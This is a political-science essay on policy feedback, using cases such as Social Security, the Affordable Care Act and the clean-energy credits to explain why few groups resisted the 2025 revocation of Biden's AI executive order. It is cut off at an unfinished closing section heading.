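# Building Lasting Political Support for AI Safeguards: Policy Feedback and Its Limits

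## How policies create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the effect an existing policy has on later politics, and through politics on its own future. Political scientists developed the idea mostly by studying pensions, health insurance and welfare. It matters for AI because a new government can drop the last one's safeguards, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. A safeguard here is any rule, standard or institution, binding or voluntary, meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Its durability is how long it stays in force with its substance intact, especially after power changes hands. Durability depends a good deal on whether anyone with influence would lose something if the safeguard were removed.

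In a 1935 book about tariffs, the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics." This reversed the usual account of lawmaking, in which groups press their demands, politicians bargain, and a policy results. A tariff enriches the industries it shelters, which then have both the money and the motive to fight for the next tariff. In *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, a review of the field, Andrea Louise Campbell (2012) dates the study of policy feedback from Schattschneider's book.

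Nearly sixty years later, in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), Paul Pierson still found the research mostly anecdotal and proposed two general mechanisms. The first is that policies supply resources and incentives. A program may give people money, free time or an organization that they can use in politics, and a reason to do so. One of his examples is the Farm Bureau, a lobby for American farmers that, in the economist Mancur Olson's judgment, the government had created.

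Pierson's other mechanism is information. A policy gives people cues about what their interests are, who their allies might be and whether their representatives are looking after them. This works only if people can see the policy. Campbell, citing Suzanne Mettler's work, reports that Americans who get a tax credit for child care or college tuition tend not to recognize it as a government benefit, and so pay less attention to what the government does with it.

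Together, the two mechanisms can produce a constituency, which is a group with a continuing stake in a policy and some means of defending it. Without those means, the group can do little to protect the policy from attack.

Feedback can also hurt a policy. Self-reinforcing feedback makes a policy more likely to survive or expand, while self-undermining feedback makes it more likely to be cut, replaced or repealed. (Some writers call these "positive" and "negative" feedback, but another school uses the same two words in nearly the opposite sense.) One policy can produce both. Pensions for Union veterans of the US Civil War swelled the membership of a veterans' organization that lobbied for more generous pensions. But the pensions also became known for corrupt patronage, which helped delay a general old-age pension for decades.

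### Five families of mechanism

Later scholars have sorted the ways in which a policy can act on its own future into five families:

- Economic returns. People and firms invest in living under a policy, so the cost of switching rises with time. A country that drives on the right could change sides, but only by rebuilding junctions and retraining every driver.
- Constituencies and public opinion. A steady flow of benefits pays for the organizations that defend it. Where governments restrict imports, the sheltered firms and their workers both lobby to keep the restrictions.
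- Information and interpretation. What officials learn about a program, and how the public sees its recipients, affects the next decision. American voters tend to regard retired workers as deserving and welfare recipients as undeserving, and the two groups' programs have fared accordingly.
- Finance. A tax reserved for one purpose keeps a program out of the yearly fight over the budget. Fuel taxes do this for roads, until efficient and electric cars eat into the revenue.
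- State capacity. A program needs staff, and the staff may become its advocates. Where they dislike it, the program suffers: US Treasury officials have little fondness for tax breaks, which may be one reason why old tax breaks are easier to abolish than old spending programs.

The families of mechanisms overlap, and most of the mechanisms can either build or erode support for a policy. They also depend on events the policy did not cause, above all which party holds office.

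### Social Security

Social Security, the federal old-age pension in the United States, shows most of these mechanisms. Congress passed it in 1935. Workers and employers fund it through a payroll tax, and a worker's pension depends on past earnings. President Franklin Roosevelt saw the political value of these contributions, which he said gave people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits (quoted in Campbell 2002, *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*). His claim is loose as economics, since today's workers pay for today's pensioners and the link between what one person pays in and gets out is indirect. But most Americans think of the program as insurance they have bought, and a politician who proposes to cut it has to deal with that belief.

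The payroll tax also made the program awkward to replace. The government spends the receipts on current pensions, so nothing is left to put into private accounts. Any generation that moved to such accounts would have to pay for its parents' pensions as well as its own.

Social Security did not pay benefits widely until the 1950s, according to Harvard Magazine's *Making Things Happen* (2003), so for well over a decade it had no large group of recipients to defend it. The civil servants who ran it protected it from cutbacks during the Second World War, when it had opponents both inside and outside the federal government. After the war, they helped set the agenda of the advisory councils that periodically reviewed it. They also lobbied Congress and successive presidents for larger benefits and for new programs, including Medicare, the health insurance for older people that Congress adopted in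 1965. Wilbur Cohen, one of Social Security's architects, talked of expanding it gradually, adding "slices" that would in time make "a nice sandwich."

By the 1970s nearly all older Americans had coverage, and the pensions were large enough to keep most of them out of poverty. Campbell, whose research on this group is the best-known evidence for policy feedback among ordinary citizens, describes three changes that followed. Retirement on a secure income gave older people money and time. They took more interest in government because their living now visibly depended on it. And because the pensions started at a set age, they turned a scattered population into a group that parties and lobbies could appeal to.

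The main lobby to do so was AARP, formerly the American Association of Retired Persons, which grew alongside the program. It attracted members by offering insurance to fill gaps in Medicare's coverage, rather than relying on political conviction. By the time of Campbell's 2002 article, half of older Americans belonged.

Campbell recounts in *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of her 2003 book *How Policies Make Citizens*, that older Americans took part in politics less than younger people in the 1950s. By the early 1980s they had overtaken the young in voting, donating and contacting officials, she writes in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*. In 1996, according to her 2002 article, people aged 65 and over were 7 percent more likely to vote than those aged 35 to 64, and 27 percent more likely than those under 35. Twelve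 percent of the oldest group gave money to a campaign, compared with 9 percent of the middle group and 3 percent of the youngest.

They used this capacity when someone threatened the program. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees and delaying cost-of-living increases. Older people sent a surge of letters to Congress, and the proposals soon failed.

None of this proves that the pension caused the activity. Pensions were not randomly assigned, and older Americans in 1980 also differed from those of 1950 in health and schooling. Campbell lists this kind of problem among the weaknesses of the field. Her better evidence comes from differences among older people. In most of American politics the rich take part more than the poor, but on Social Security the pattern reverses where dependence on the program would predict. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older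 people drew over 80 percent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth drew 18 percent. Higher-income older people were much less likely to write to an official to complain about Social Security. Voting and donating with the program in mind rose with income at first and then fell. A general sense of civic duty in old age would not produce that pattern.

The sample was small, though, with 235 older respondents in a 1990 survey. Income had a statistically significant effect on letter-writing only when Campbell tested it jointly with its square. Some of the letters may also have been about late or mistaken payments rather than defending the program.

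Other research limits how far the case generalizes. *Always the third rail* (Lynch and Myrskyla 2009) compared attitudes to public pensions across countries and found that support for the existing system varied a good deal. It also found that general views of the welfare state affected what pensioners thought about reform. Lynch and Myrskyla took this as evidence against the idea that recipients everywhere defend their pensions out of self-interest. Their finding and Campbell's can both be right, because theirs concerns opinions and Campbell's concerns actions, which policies seem to change more reliably.

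A benefit can also mobilize its sponsor's opponents. Old-Age Assistance was a separate, means-tested pension in the same 1935 law. According to *Electoral Effects of Social Policy*, the pension brought elderly Republicans to the polls and so hurt Roosevelt's results in Republican-leaning counties.

### Why safety rules are harder

According to Campbell, a program tends to create defenders when its benefits are large, when people can trace those benefits to the government and expect to receive them for a long time, and when recipients can find one another. Social Security has all of these features, but a rule that makes an AI developer test a model before release has almost none of them. If the rule prevents an accident, the people who would have been hurt never learn that it protected them. Its repeal is also hard to notice, because the effects may appear only years later or never, whereas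 a pensioner notices a smaller payment within the month.

Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a benefit that goes to everyone attracts so little organized support, even from people who want it. People enjoy the benefit whether or not they helped obtain it. Each person in a large group therefore weighs the full burden of taking part against a tiny share of the gain, and most don't take part. In a small group, one member's share may be big enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

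Suppose, for illustration, that a safety rule prevents $1 billion of harm a year, spread over 330 million people, and costs five companies $100 million each. The rule's benefits are twice its costs, but each citizen gains only about $3, less than the value of the time needed to write to a legislator. Each company has $100 million at stake, so it has good reason to spend heavily on lobbying against the rule.

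Olson thought that large groups overcome the problem mainly by compulsion or by "selective incentives," rewards that only members receive. AARP's insurance is one such incentive. People joined for the coverage, and their membership also supported AARP's political lobbying.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Political Organizations* (1973), and later in a textbook, sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. His scheme gives four kinds of politics:

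| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few get the benefits** | Interest-group politics: organized rivals fight it out, as employers and unions do over labor law | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone else notices, as with many tariffs |
| **Many get the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: opponents are organized and supporters are not, as with limits on pollution | Majoritarian politics: most people expect both to pay and to gain, as with Social Security at the start |

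Most AI safeguards belong in the lower left cell. The costs fall first on frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, while the benefits are spread across the public. Wilson called this politics entrepreneurial because such a policy usually needs a champion, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, who can rouse a public that would not organize on its own. Champions do best after a scandal or a disaster. Public attention later moves elsewhere, but the companies that bear the rule's costs remain involved when officials enforce or revise it.

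Pierson distrusted neat typologies of this sort. He pointed to Elizabeth Sanders's history of natural gas regulation, in which the same type of policy seemed to produce different politics in different periods. Social Security itself moved from one category to another. It began as a promise to nearly everyone, and within about forty years it had acquired a well-organized group that would fight for it.

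A safeguard could gain defenders in a similar way if some people earned a living from it, or had already spent money to comply and did not want rivals to escape the same expense. Such people would have a selective incentive to defend the rule, whatever they thought about the dangers of AI. They may be the most dependable defenders of a policy whose public benefit is nearly invisible. However, they would be loyal to the part of the rule that benefits them financially. Private providers of publicly funded health care in the United States have rarely been hostile to the programs that pay them, but they have opposed expansions that threatened their fees or their independence.

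## How often such defenders save a policy

People who say that a government program, once started, never ends are thinking of the survivors, such as Social Security and the interstate highways. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to laws after they pass, made this point in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and cited a study that also counted the failures.

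That study, *After Enactment* (2010) by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracks every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 to see which ones ended and what raised the risk. According to Patashnik's summary, a program is most vulnerable in its first ten years, when it has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing form. If that risk held steady, 34 to 40 percent of programs would end or change form within ten years.

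Berry, Burden and Howell also found that a program's fate depended heavily on how far the party balance in Congress had shifted since its enactment. Programs did worse when their sponsors' party had lost seats. Most federal programs give money or services to somebody, so most presumably had beneficiaries with a reason to defend them, but having beneficiaries is evidently not enough to save a program.

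### Two reforms with organized losers

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is about reforms that help the general public at the expense of well-organized groups, as most AI safeguards would. Some of these reforms lasted, and others gradually weakened.

Airline deregulation has lasted through many bankruptcies and decades of complaints from passengers. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Most of the big airlines liked this arrangement because it kept competitors out. When Congress ended it, they had to reorganize, and they built networks around hub airports. Low-fare carriers, whose whole business depended on setting their own prices, expanded. Airlines that had once lobbied together now wanted different things from the government. Congress also abolished the Board, so the industry no longer had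 an agency it could ask for protection.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did not hold up as well. With support from both parties, Congress lowered income tax rates and paid for the cuts by closing tax breaks. It then raised the top rate in 1990 and 1993 and kept adding new breaks.

Patashnik's explanation depends on whether firms made investments that would lose value if the old policy came back, and whether the coalition behind the old policy broke up. Both happened in the airline industry. But hardly any firm had built its business on a tax code with few breaks, and the lobbyists who lost in 1986 could return the next year and ask for something new.

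Another possible reason for the difference is that Congress works on taxes almost every year, which gave the tax reform's opponents constant chances to weaken it little by little. Bringing back airline regulation would have taken a major new law. Two cases are too few to show which explanation matters more.

### The Affordable Care Act in 2017

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded health insurance in the United States by subsidizing private plans and widening Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes. No Republican voted for the final bill, and the party campaigned on repeal for the next seven years. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The House passed a repeal bill by 217 to 213, but in July the Senate rejected a much narrower version by 51 to 49, with three Republicans joining the Democrats.

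By then about 20 million people had gained coverage, and hospitals depended on the revenue those patients brought. Several Republican governors who had accepted the Medicaid money lobbied to keep it. Supporters of the law also outnumbered opponents for the first time since 2010, according to a commentary that Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi cite in *Beyond Positive and Negative*. Policy feedback theory predicts all of this.

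The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a single vote decided the outcome, and almost any influence on such a vote can look decisive. One of the three Republicans, John McCain, had objected to the rushed procedure as well as to the bill.

The law also lost several important parts. The legal scholar Gabriel Scheffler (2024) calls these its "ghosts" and notes that some of them disappeared with little fuss. In 2012 the Supreme Court let states refuse the Medicaid expansion. In December 2017, five months after the failed repeal, Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance. Two years later it repealed a tax on expensive employer health plans that had never taken effect. Scheffler attributes the losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs," in which choices that help a law pass make it less likely to last.

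The penalty and the tax resemble an AI safeguard more than the subsidies do. They imposed costs on identifiable people to provide a general benefit, and few people organized to defend them.

### The clean-energy credits in 2025

The Biden administration and its allies tried to build a constituency with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Its tax credits rewarded companies for generating clean electricity and for making batteries, solar panels and similar equipment in the United States. Supporters hoped the companies and the voters who gained jobs would protect the policy from repeal. Like the Affordable Care Act, the act passed without any Republican votes.

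Republican areas received 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs, according to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans from these areas urged their leaders to preserve the law, according to Energy Central. In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 who might oppose a full repeal, based partly on the money flowing into their districts.

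A handful of them could have blocked the repeal bill, which finally passed the House 218 to 214, but almost none voted against it. Republicans held 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from the manufacturing credit, and The Spokesman-Review reported that all 17 members had voted for the bill.

President Trump signed the bill on July 4, 2025. It canceled most of the 2022 law's grant and loan programs, phased out the credits for wind and solar power, and put new restrictions on the other credits (Bermel 2026, *Glass Half Full*).

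The American Clean Power Association, the industry's main trade group, spent $3.8 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, more than seven times what it had spent in the first, according to Axios (2025). Its chief executive, Jason Grumet, said in E&E News that "we all failed to appreciate just the intensity of the desire to undo" Biden's policies. Nuclear and geothermal companies won longer phaseouts. Their lobbying may have helped, but Republicans already liked nuclear power more than wind and might have given it a longer phaseout anyway.

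The credits were also harder to defend because cutting them was one part of a huge bill that extended the president's tax cuts, and the savings helped pay for it. A Republican who wanted to save a battery factory had to vote against the party's main legislation of the year. The senators who opposed repeal in 2017 were voting on health care alone.

### Why the beneficiaries did so little

In *After the Green Vortex*, Ted Nordhaus called the House vote "the nail in the coffin" for the political theory behind the act. Later research suggests a narrower explanation, that the credits reached people in a way that gave them little reason to defend federal policy.

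*Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 5,026 American adults and calculates each respondent's distance from new clean-energy projects. It compares people in the same state, adjusting for local conditions that might affect where companies build. The fifth of respondents who lived nearest to new projects were about 6 percentage points more likely than the farthest fifth to say they had noticed one, but no more likely to hold President Biden responsible for such investment. The results rule out an effect on credit or blame for Biden larger than about 7 points, but not a small one.

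Nationally, 41 percent thought Biden bore much of the responsibility for new clean-energy investment in their state, 8 points fewer than thought so of their governor. Gazmararian and his coauthors think the gap is due to what people were hearing. They collected public statements about 327 factory projects and found that governors commented on far more of the projects than the White House did. Companies most often thanked governors and local officials. Republican governors spoke about 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden.

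The investments didn't change many votes either. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, compared counties that received investment with similar counties that did not. It found no consistent reward or punishment in the 2024 presidential, congressional or governors' races.

Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd found the same result for the presidential race in the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*. They also interviewed people around two Ford battery plants, one in Marshall, Michigan, with 1,700 planned jobs, and one in Hardin County, Kentucky, with 5,000. Nearly everyone welcomed the jobs, but local leaders gave most of the credit to their states, which had helped buy land and connect it to roads and power. The leaders also assumed that the plants were safe because Ford had already spent so much. One said that the money was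 in place and that taking away incentives would not change that.

This complicates Patashnik's point about investment. Money already spent can give a firm a reason to defend a policy, but it can also lead people nearby to think the policy is no longer needed. The local leaders were too confident. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

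Leaders of the construction and electrical unions understood what the federal credits were doing, although one had trouble persuading his members that the new administration would take the benefits away. The future factory workers couldn't help, since most had not been hired yet and many did not live in the area. Opponents of the Michigan plant lived locally, and in August 2024 three of them ran for the township board against members who had backed it. All three won their primaries.

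Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, offers the main evidence on the other side. The 2022 law paid a bonus for projects in certain areas that relied on fossil fuels and had unemployment at or above the national average. Balkir compared counties that qualified with others that had similar fossil-fuel employment but did not. Support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points more in the qualifying counties. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party, it rose by 10.5 points, from a base of 50 percent. Construction wages also rose by 7 percent.

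Balkir calls this a positive feedback loop, and it may be one, but the counties differed in unemployment and might have diverged for other reasons. His findings are also compatible with those of Gazmararian and colleagues. A person may come to like wind farms without knowing that a federal tax credit paid for part of them, and telling a pollster that they like wind farms puts no pressure on a member of Congress. Gazmararian and colleagues conclude that if such investments create feedback, it will probably come through organized interest groups, which can follow policy changes more closely than voters do.

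### Telling feedback from existing strength

A policy that passes with broad support and is still in force thirty years later may have created its own defenders, or the groups that were strong enough to pass it may have stayed strong. In the second case, it would have survived without any feedback. Most of the evidence for policy feedback has some difficulty telling these explanations apart.

Busemeyer and colleagues describe how hard it is to tell cause from effect when comparing countries. If people in countries with generous welfare states support them, the policies may have shaped public opinion, or public opinion may have shaped the policies. The evidence for the pattern is also shaky, and one of the more careful studies they review found little sign of it.

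The polls on the Affordable Care Act can also be read in two ways. Christopher Wlezien, another political scientist, has argued that the public behaves like a thermostat, wanting less from government when it does more, and vice versa. On that view, the law became popular in 2017 because Republicans were threatening to repeal it. A constituency created by the law would have produced the same rise in the polls.

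Comparing the health law with the clean-energy credits avoids part of the problem. Neither had Republican votes when it passed, so a broad original coalition can't explain why one fared better. But the two differed in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the reason. For example, the health law was seven years old when it faced repeal, while the credits were less than three.

Daniel Galvin and Chloe Thurston doubt that feedback is common. In *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* (2017), they argue that Democrats have long expected major laws to produce grateful voters, and that President Obama neglected his party's organization as a result. In a later paper, *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, they argue more generally that policies do not "even very often" generate their own support, and that those that do give little reason to expect lasting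 loyalty to a party.

The 1996 welfare reform, passed under a Democratic president, introduced work requirements and time limits that the public wanted. Yet Campbell reports that the public became no more positive about the program, its recipients or the Democratic Party.

The point about party loyalty matters less for a safeguard than for a party, because a safeguard doesn't need its defenders to vote for whoever created it and may be safer if they support different parties. But if policies seldom build support of any kind, a designer can't assume that a constituency will form and has to identify who would defend the safeguard.

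### When defenders have made a difference

Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer attribute failures of policy feedback to weak policy design, a lack of support from surrounding institutions, and bad timing. The clean-energy credits had all three problems. They reached voters indirectly through companies, they depended on politicians who had partisan reasons to keep quiet about them, and they faced repeal while companies were still building many of the factories. More time might not have saved them, though. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law earlier in Biden's term would have produced much more enthusiasm by the next election. They argue that the credits helped battery plants that were already under way, so an earlier law would probably not have brought the jobs any sooner.

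Defenders seem to have mattered most where repeal would have taken away something they already had and knew they would lose. Medicaid patients and hospitals were in that position in 2017, unlike the future employees of a battery plant, who did not yet have their jobs.

Defenders are also more likely to save a policy if they need it to continue. A low-fare airline needs the freedom to set prices for as long as it operates, whereas the local leaders in Michigan cared about one plant and believed its funding was secure. A company that has passed a required safety test might care just as little whether the requirement survives, unless it expects to gain from its competitors having to take the test too.

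Finally, the defenders need influence with whoever holds power. The Republican governors who wanted to keep Medicaid money had some influence with Republican senators. The wind and solar lobby had far less, and its record spending did not make up for that. Even well-placed defenders may give up a policy if saving it means losing something their party wants more, as House Republicans with battery factories in their districts did in 2025.

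## Why few groups resisted the revocation of the 2023 AI executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, was the broadest set of AI safeguards the US government had adopted. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The revocation was one line in Executive Order 14148, which canceled 78 orders and memoranda. A legal note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists it as item (ggg), the 59th on the list.

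Revoking Biden's order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, Trump signed another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), which required three of his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's. Only some of that work lasted, so each part has to be examined separately.

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. The table lists its main parts. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

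| Part | What it required | Who gained | Who paid | After revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | Developers report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | The public; security officials | Frontier developers | The duty lapsed, with a permanent rule still unfinished |
| Cloud computing | Commerce proposes a rule making US cloud companies report foreigners who train large models on their machines | Security officials | Cloud companies | Commerce had proposed the rule in January 2024 but not finished it |
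| Testing guidance | NIST writes guidelines for testing models, and a supplement to its risk framework | Developers and their customers | Taxpayers | The published guidance stayed available for voluntary use |
| Critical infrastructure | Agencies assess AI risks every year; Homeland Security sets up an advisory board | The public; infrastructure operators | Agencies | Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025 |
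| Synthetic DNA | Federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences | The public | Suppliers and laboratories | Trump ordered a rewrite in May 2025 |
| Workers | The Labor Department writes principles for employers that use AI | Workers | Employers that followed them | The principles lost White House backing |
| Government AI | Agencies follow safety rules when they use or buy AI | People subject to agency decisions | Agencies and their suppliers | The White House budget office replaced the rules in April 2025 |
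| Research computing | The National Science Foundation runs a pilot giving researchers computing power and data | Academic researchers | Taxpayers and corporate donors | The pilot continued |

Most of these parts were instructions to the government itself. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. The officials who gained work or authority from the order now answered to the president who had revoked it, so they could hardly campaign against him. Unions could speak for workers, but the order had given workers only voluntary principles. The academic researchers came closest to being a constituency because they were receiving something they used.

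### The duty to report test results

The reporting duty was the order's clearest burden on frontier developers. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information from companies. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control.

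Companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected the training process and the parameters from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order required only reporting, so a company could still release a model that did badly.

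The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, at about a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. At its full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though actual training would take longer.

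The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had begun requiring these reports. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The proposal kept the order's model threshold of 10^26 operations but raised the connection speed at which a cluster qualified from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau said it needed the information to make sure the technology was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was hard for adversaries to misuse.

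The proposed reporting rule drew criticism before it had any obvious supporters. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing power as the threshold on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. AGORA's entry on the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have completed it in the two months before Trump revoked Biden's order. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the rule rested mainly on that order and the Defense Production Act of 1950. The revocation left the Act in place, so a later president could use it again.

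The reporting duty could have run for years without gaining many defenders. The reports went to the government in confidence, so no customer, insurer or investor could use them. Developers reported on their own tests, so no outside auditor earned a fee. The public could not see whether a report had ever prevented any harm. A quarterly report also cost too little to hold back a competitor, so developers had little reason to defend the duty as a burden on their rivals.

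### Who campaigned against the order, and who defended it

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and called the order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation."

Some venture investors had also opposed the order from the start. In November 2023 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm backs many AI start-ups, signed a letter to Biden with other investors, founders and researchers. They argued that the order's definition of a dual-use model was too broad and would burden small companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. Hardly any start-up was close to the reporting threshold, so the investors were mostly worried about what rules might follow. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, citing AI policy as one of their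 reasons. David Sacks, another venture investor, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, which made him one of the three people in charge of reviewing what agencies had done under the order.

Opponents of the revocation mostly issued statements and wrote articles. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, criticized the loss of protections against discrimination. No frontier developer campaigned publicly to keep the order, although the heads of several had sat on the Homeland Security board. No one appears to have sued to restore the order.

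Advocacy groups can sue quickly when they want to. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to eliminate two regulations for every new one, and opponents sued within a week, according to *Reviewing Presidential Orders*. A court later dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the order had harmed them. Anyone suing over the revocation of the AI order would have had the same difficulty, and no law obliged Trump to keep the order.

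### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is legal. Presidents can generally repeal their predecessors' orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) points out. Its example is a 1992 order by the elder President Bush that made federal contractors tell employees they did not have to join a union. President Clinton reversed it in 1993, the younger President Bush brought the policy back in 2001, and President Obama reversed it again in 2009.

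That example also counts against the idea that the AI order was revoked because it was new. Clinton's order and the younger Bush's each lasted eight years, and the next president of the other party revoked them anyway. Organized defenders didn't save them either. Unions are among the best-organized groups in American politics, but they had little influence with a Republican president, and the employers and conservative groups on the other side had little with a Democratic one.

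More time would have helped the AI order survive only if groups had come to depend on it. Researchers might have come to rely on the computing pilot, and contractors on the purchasing rules. But it is hard to name anyone who would have lost more from ending the reporting duty after ten years than after one.

A third explanation is that much of the work was finished. Most of the order's deadlines fell within 270 days, a period that ended in July 2024, and by October the White House claimed that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks on time. Revocation could not undo the publication of a report, so there was less to fight over. This explanation fits the one-time studies and guidelines, but not the duties meant to continue, such as the company reports and the yearly infrastructure assessments, which defenders of AI safety had the most reason to protect.

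The remaining explanation is that the benefits went to no organized group. Knowing which orders presidents usually revoke helps in judging how much this explanation adds. Sharece Thrower, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, has done much of the research. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), Thrower studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 and attributed an order's lifespan to how it was made and the politics it later faced. *Between Two Fires*, an unsigned manuscript that matches a working paper Thrower has described, covers 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them, or 33 percent. In an average year an order had a 1.1 percent chance of revocation, or about 4 percent over a four-year term.

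The risk varied widely with political conditions. The table compares the main findings with the AI order's situation in January 2025. All the findings come from the manuscript except the one about divided government at signing, which comes from Thrower's 2017 article.

| Condition | Effect on the chance of revocation | The AI order |
|---|---|---|
| The other party controls Congress | Odds 86 percent lower than when the president's party does | Republicans held both chambers, which raised the risk |
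| The public disapproves of the president | Odds 83 percent lower at 46 percent disapproval than at 28 | Gallup's first reading for Trump was 48 percent, which lowered the risk |
| The president's views are far from the order's | Higher | Far apart, which raised the risk |
| The order is long or prominent | Higher | It was both, which raised the risk |
| Government was divided when the order was signed | Lower, perhaps because the president had to be moderate | Republicans held the House in 2023, which lowered the risk |

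Some of these estimates are not robust. Lowande and Poznansky repeated the 2017 analysis in *Executive Action that Lasts* after correcting errors in the data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. The corrected results were broadly similar, but adding or removing control variables could turn almost any estimate from positive to negative. One 1986 order by President Reagan accounted for about 23 percent of the revocations, and his White House described the orders it canceled as obsolete or inactive. The manuscript uses a different statistical model but draws on the same kind of official records, so it may share some of these problems.

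The most consistent finding was that presidents revoke orders by predecessors they disagree with. But Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* found that reversals averaged 7.8 percent a year after a change of party, only slightly more than the 7.1 percent when the same party kept the White House. It suggests the difference is small because most orders are routine, which the AI order was not.

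These findings and Trump's own promise make the revocation unsurprising, even without considering that few groups defended the order. But none of the findings is based on data about interest groups. Thrower, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, lists their influence on revocations as a question for future research.

David Foster, a political scientist at Florida State University, argues that weak groups tend to get weak legal protection for their policies. A strong group can get Congress to pass a law and later defend it, while a weak one has to settle for an order from a friendly president. When the next president cancels the order, people blame its legal form, although the group might have failed to protect a law too. In *Persistent unilateral action* (2024), Foster models this with groups on the left and right that spend money to move politicians' positions. If the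 right spends *R* and the left spends *L*, a president who starts at position *p* acts as if that position were *p* + *R* − *L*. The amount each group can spend depends on the policy adopted in the previous round. A policy can survive a hostile president if it adds enough to its supporters' budget, but it falls if it adds nothing.

His real-world example is cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on people who followed state laws that had legalized the drug. Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, canceled those instructions in January 2018, yet two years later the department had not visibly resumed enforcement. By then the states had a legal cannabis industry that could pressure politicians. The case is less clear-cut than the model because since 2014 Congress had also barred the department from spending money to interfere with state medical cannabis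 programs, though that ban needed supporters too.

Foster's account fits the AI order reasonably well. Congress held many hearings on AI in 2023 but passed no general safety law. The order was therefore a substitute for legislation that its supporters were too weak to get, and it did little to make them stronger.

Comparing the parts of the order gives better evidence, since they all had the same legal form, age and hostile president. The research pilot had regular users, and it continued. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body that Commerce had set up to help carry out the order, had some industry support and continued under a new name. The reporting duty had no users outside government, and it ended. This is what we would expect if defenders matter, though the Trump administration also had other reasons to like research and dislike reporting requirements. The lack of defenders probably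 explains little about why Trump revoked the order on his first day, but it may explain more about which parts survived.

### What a defender could have done

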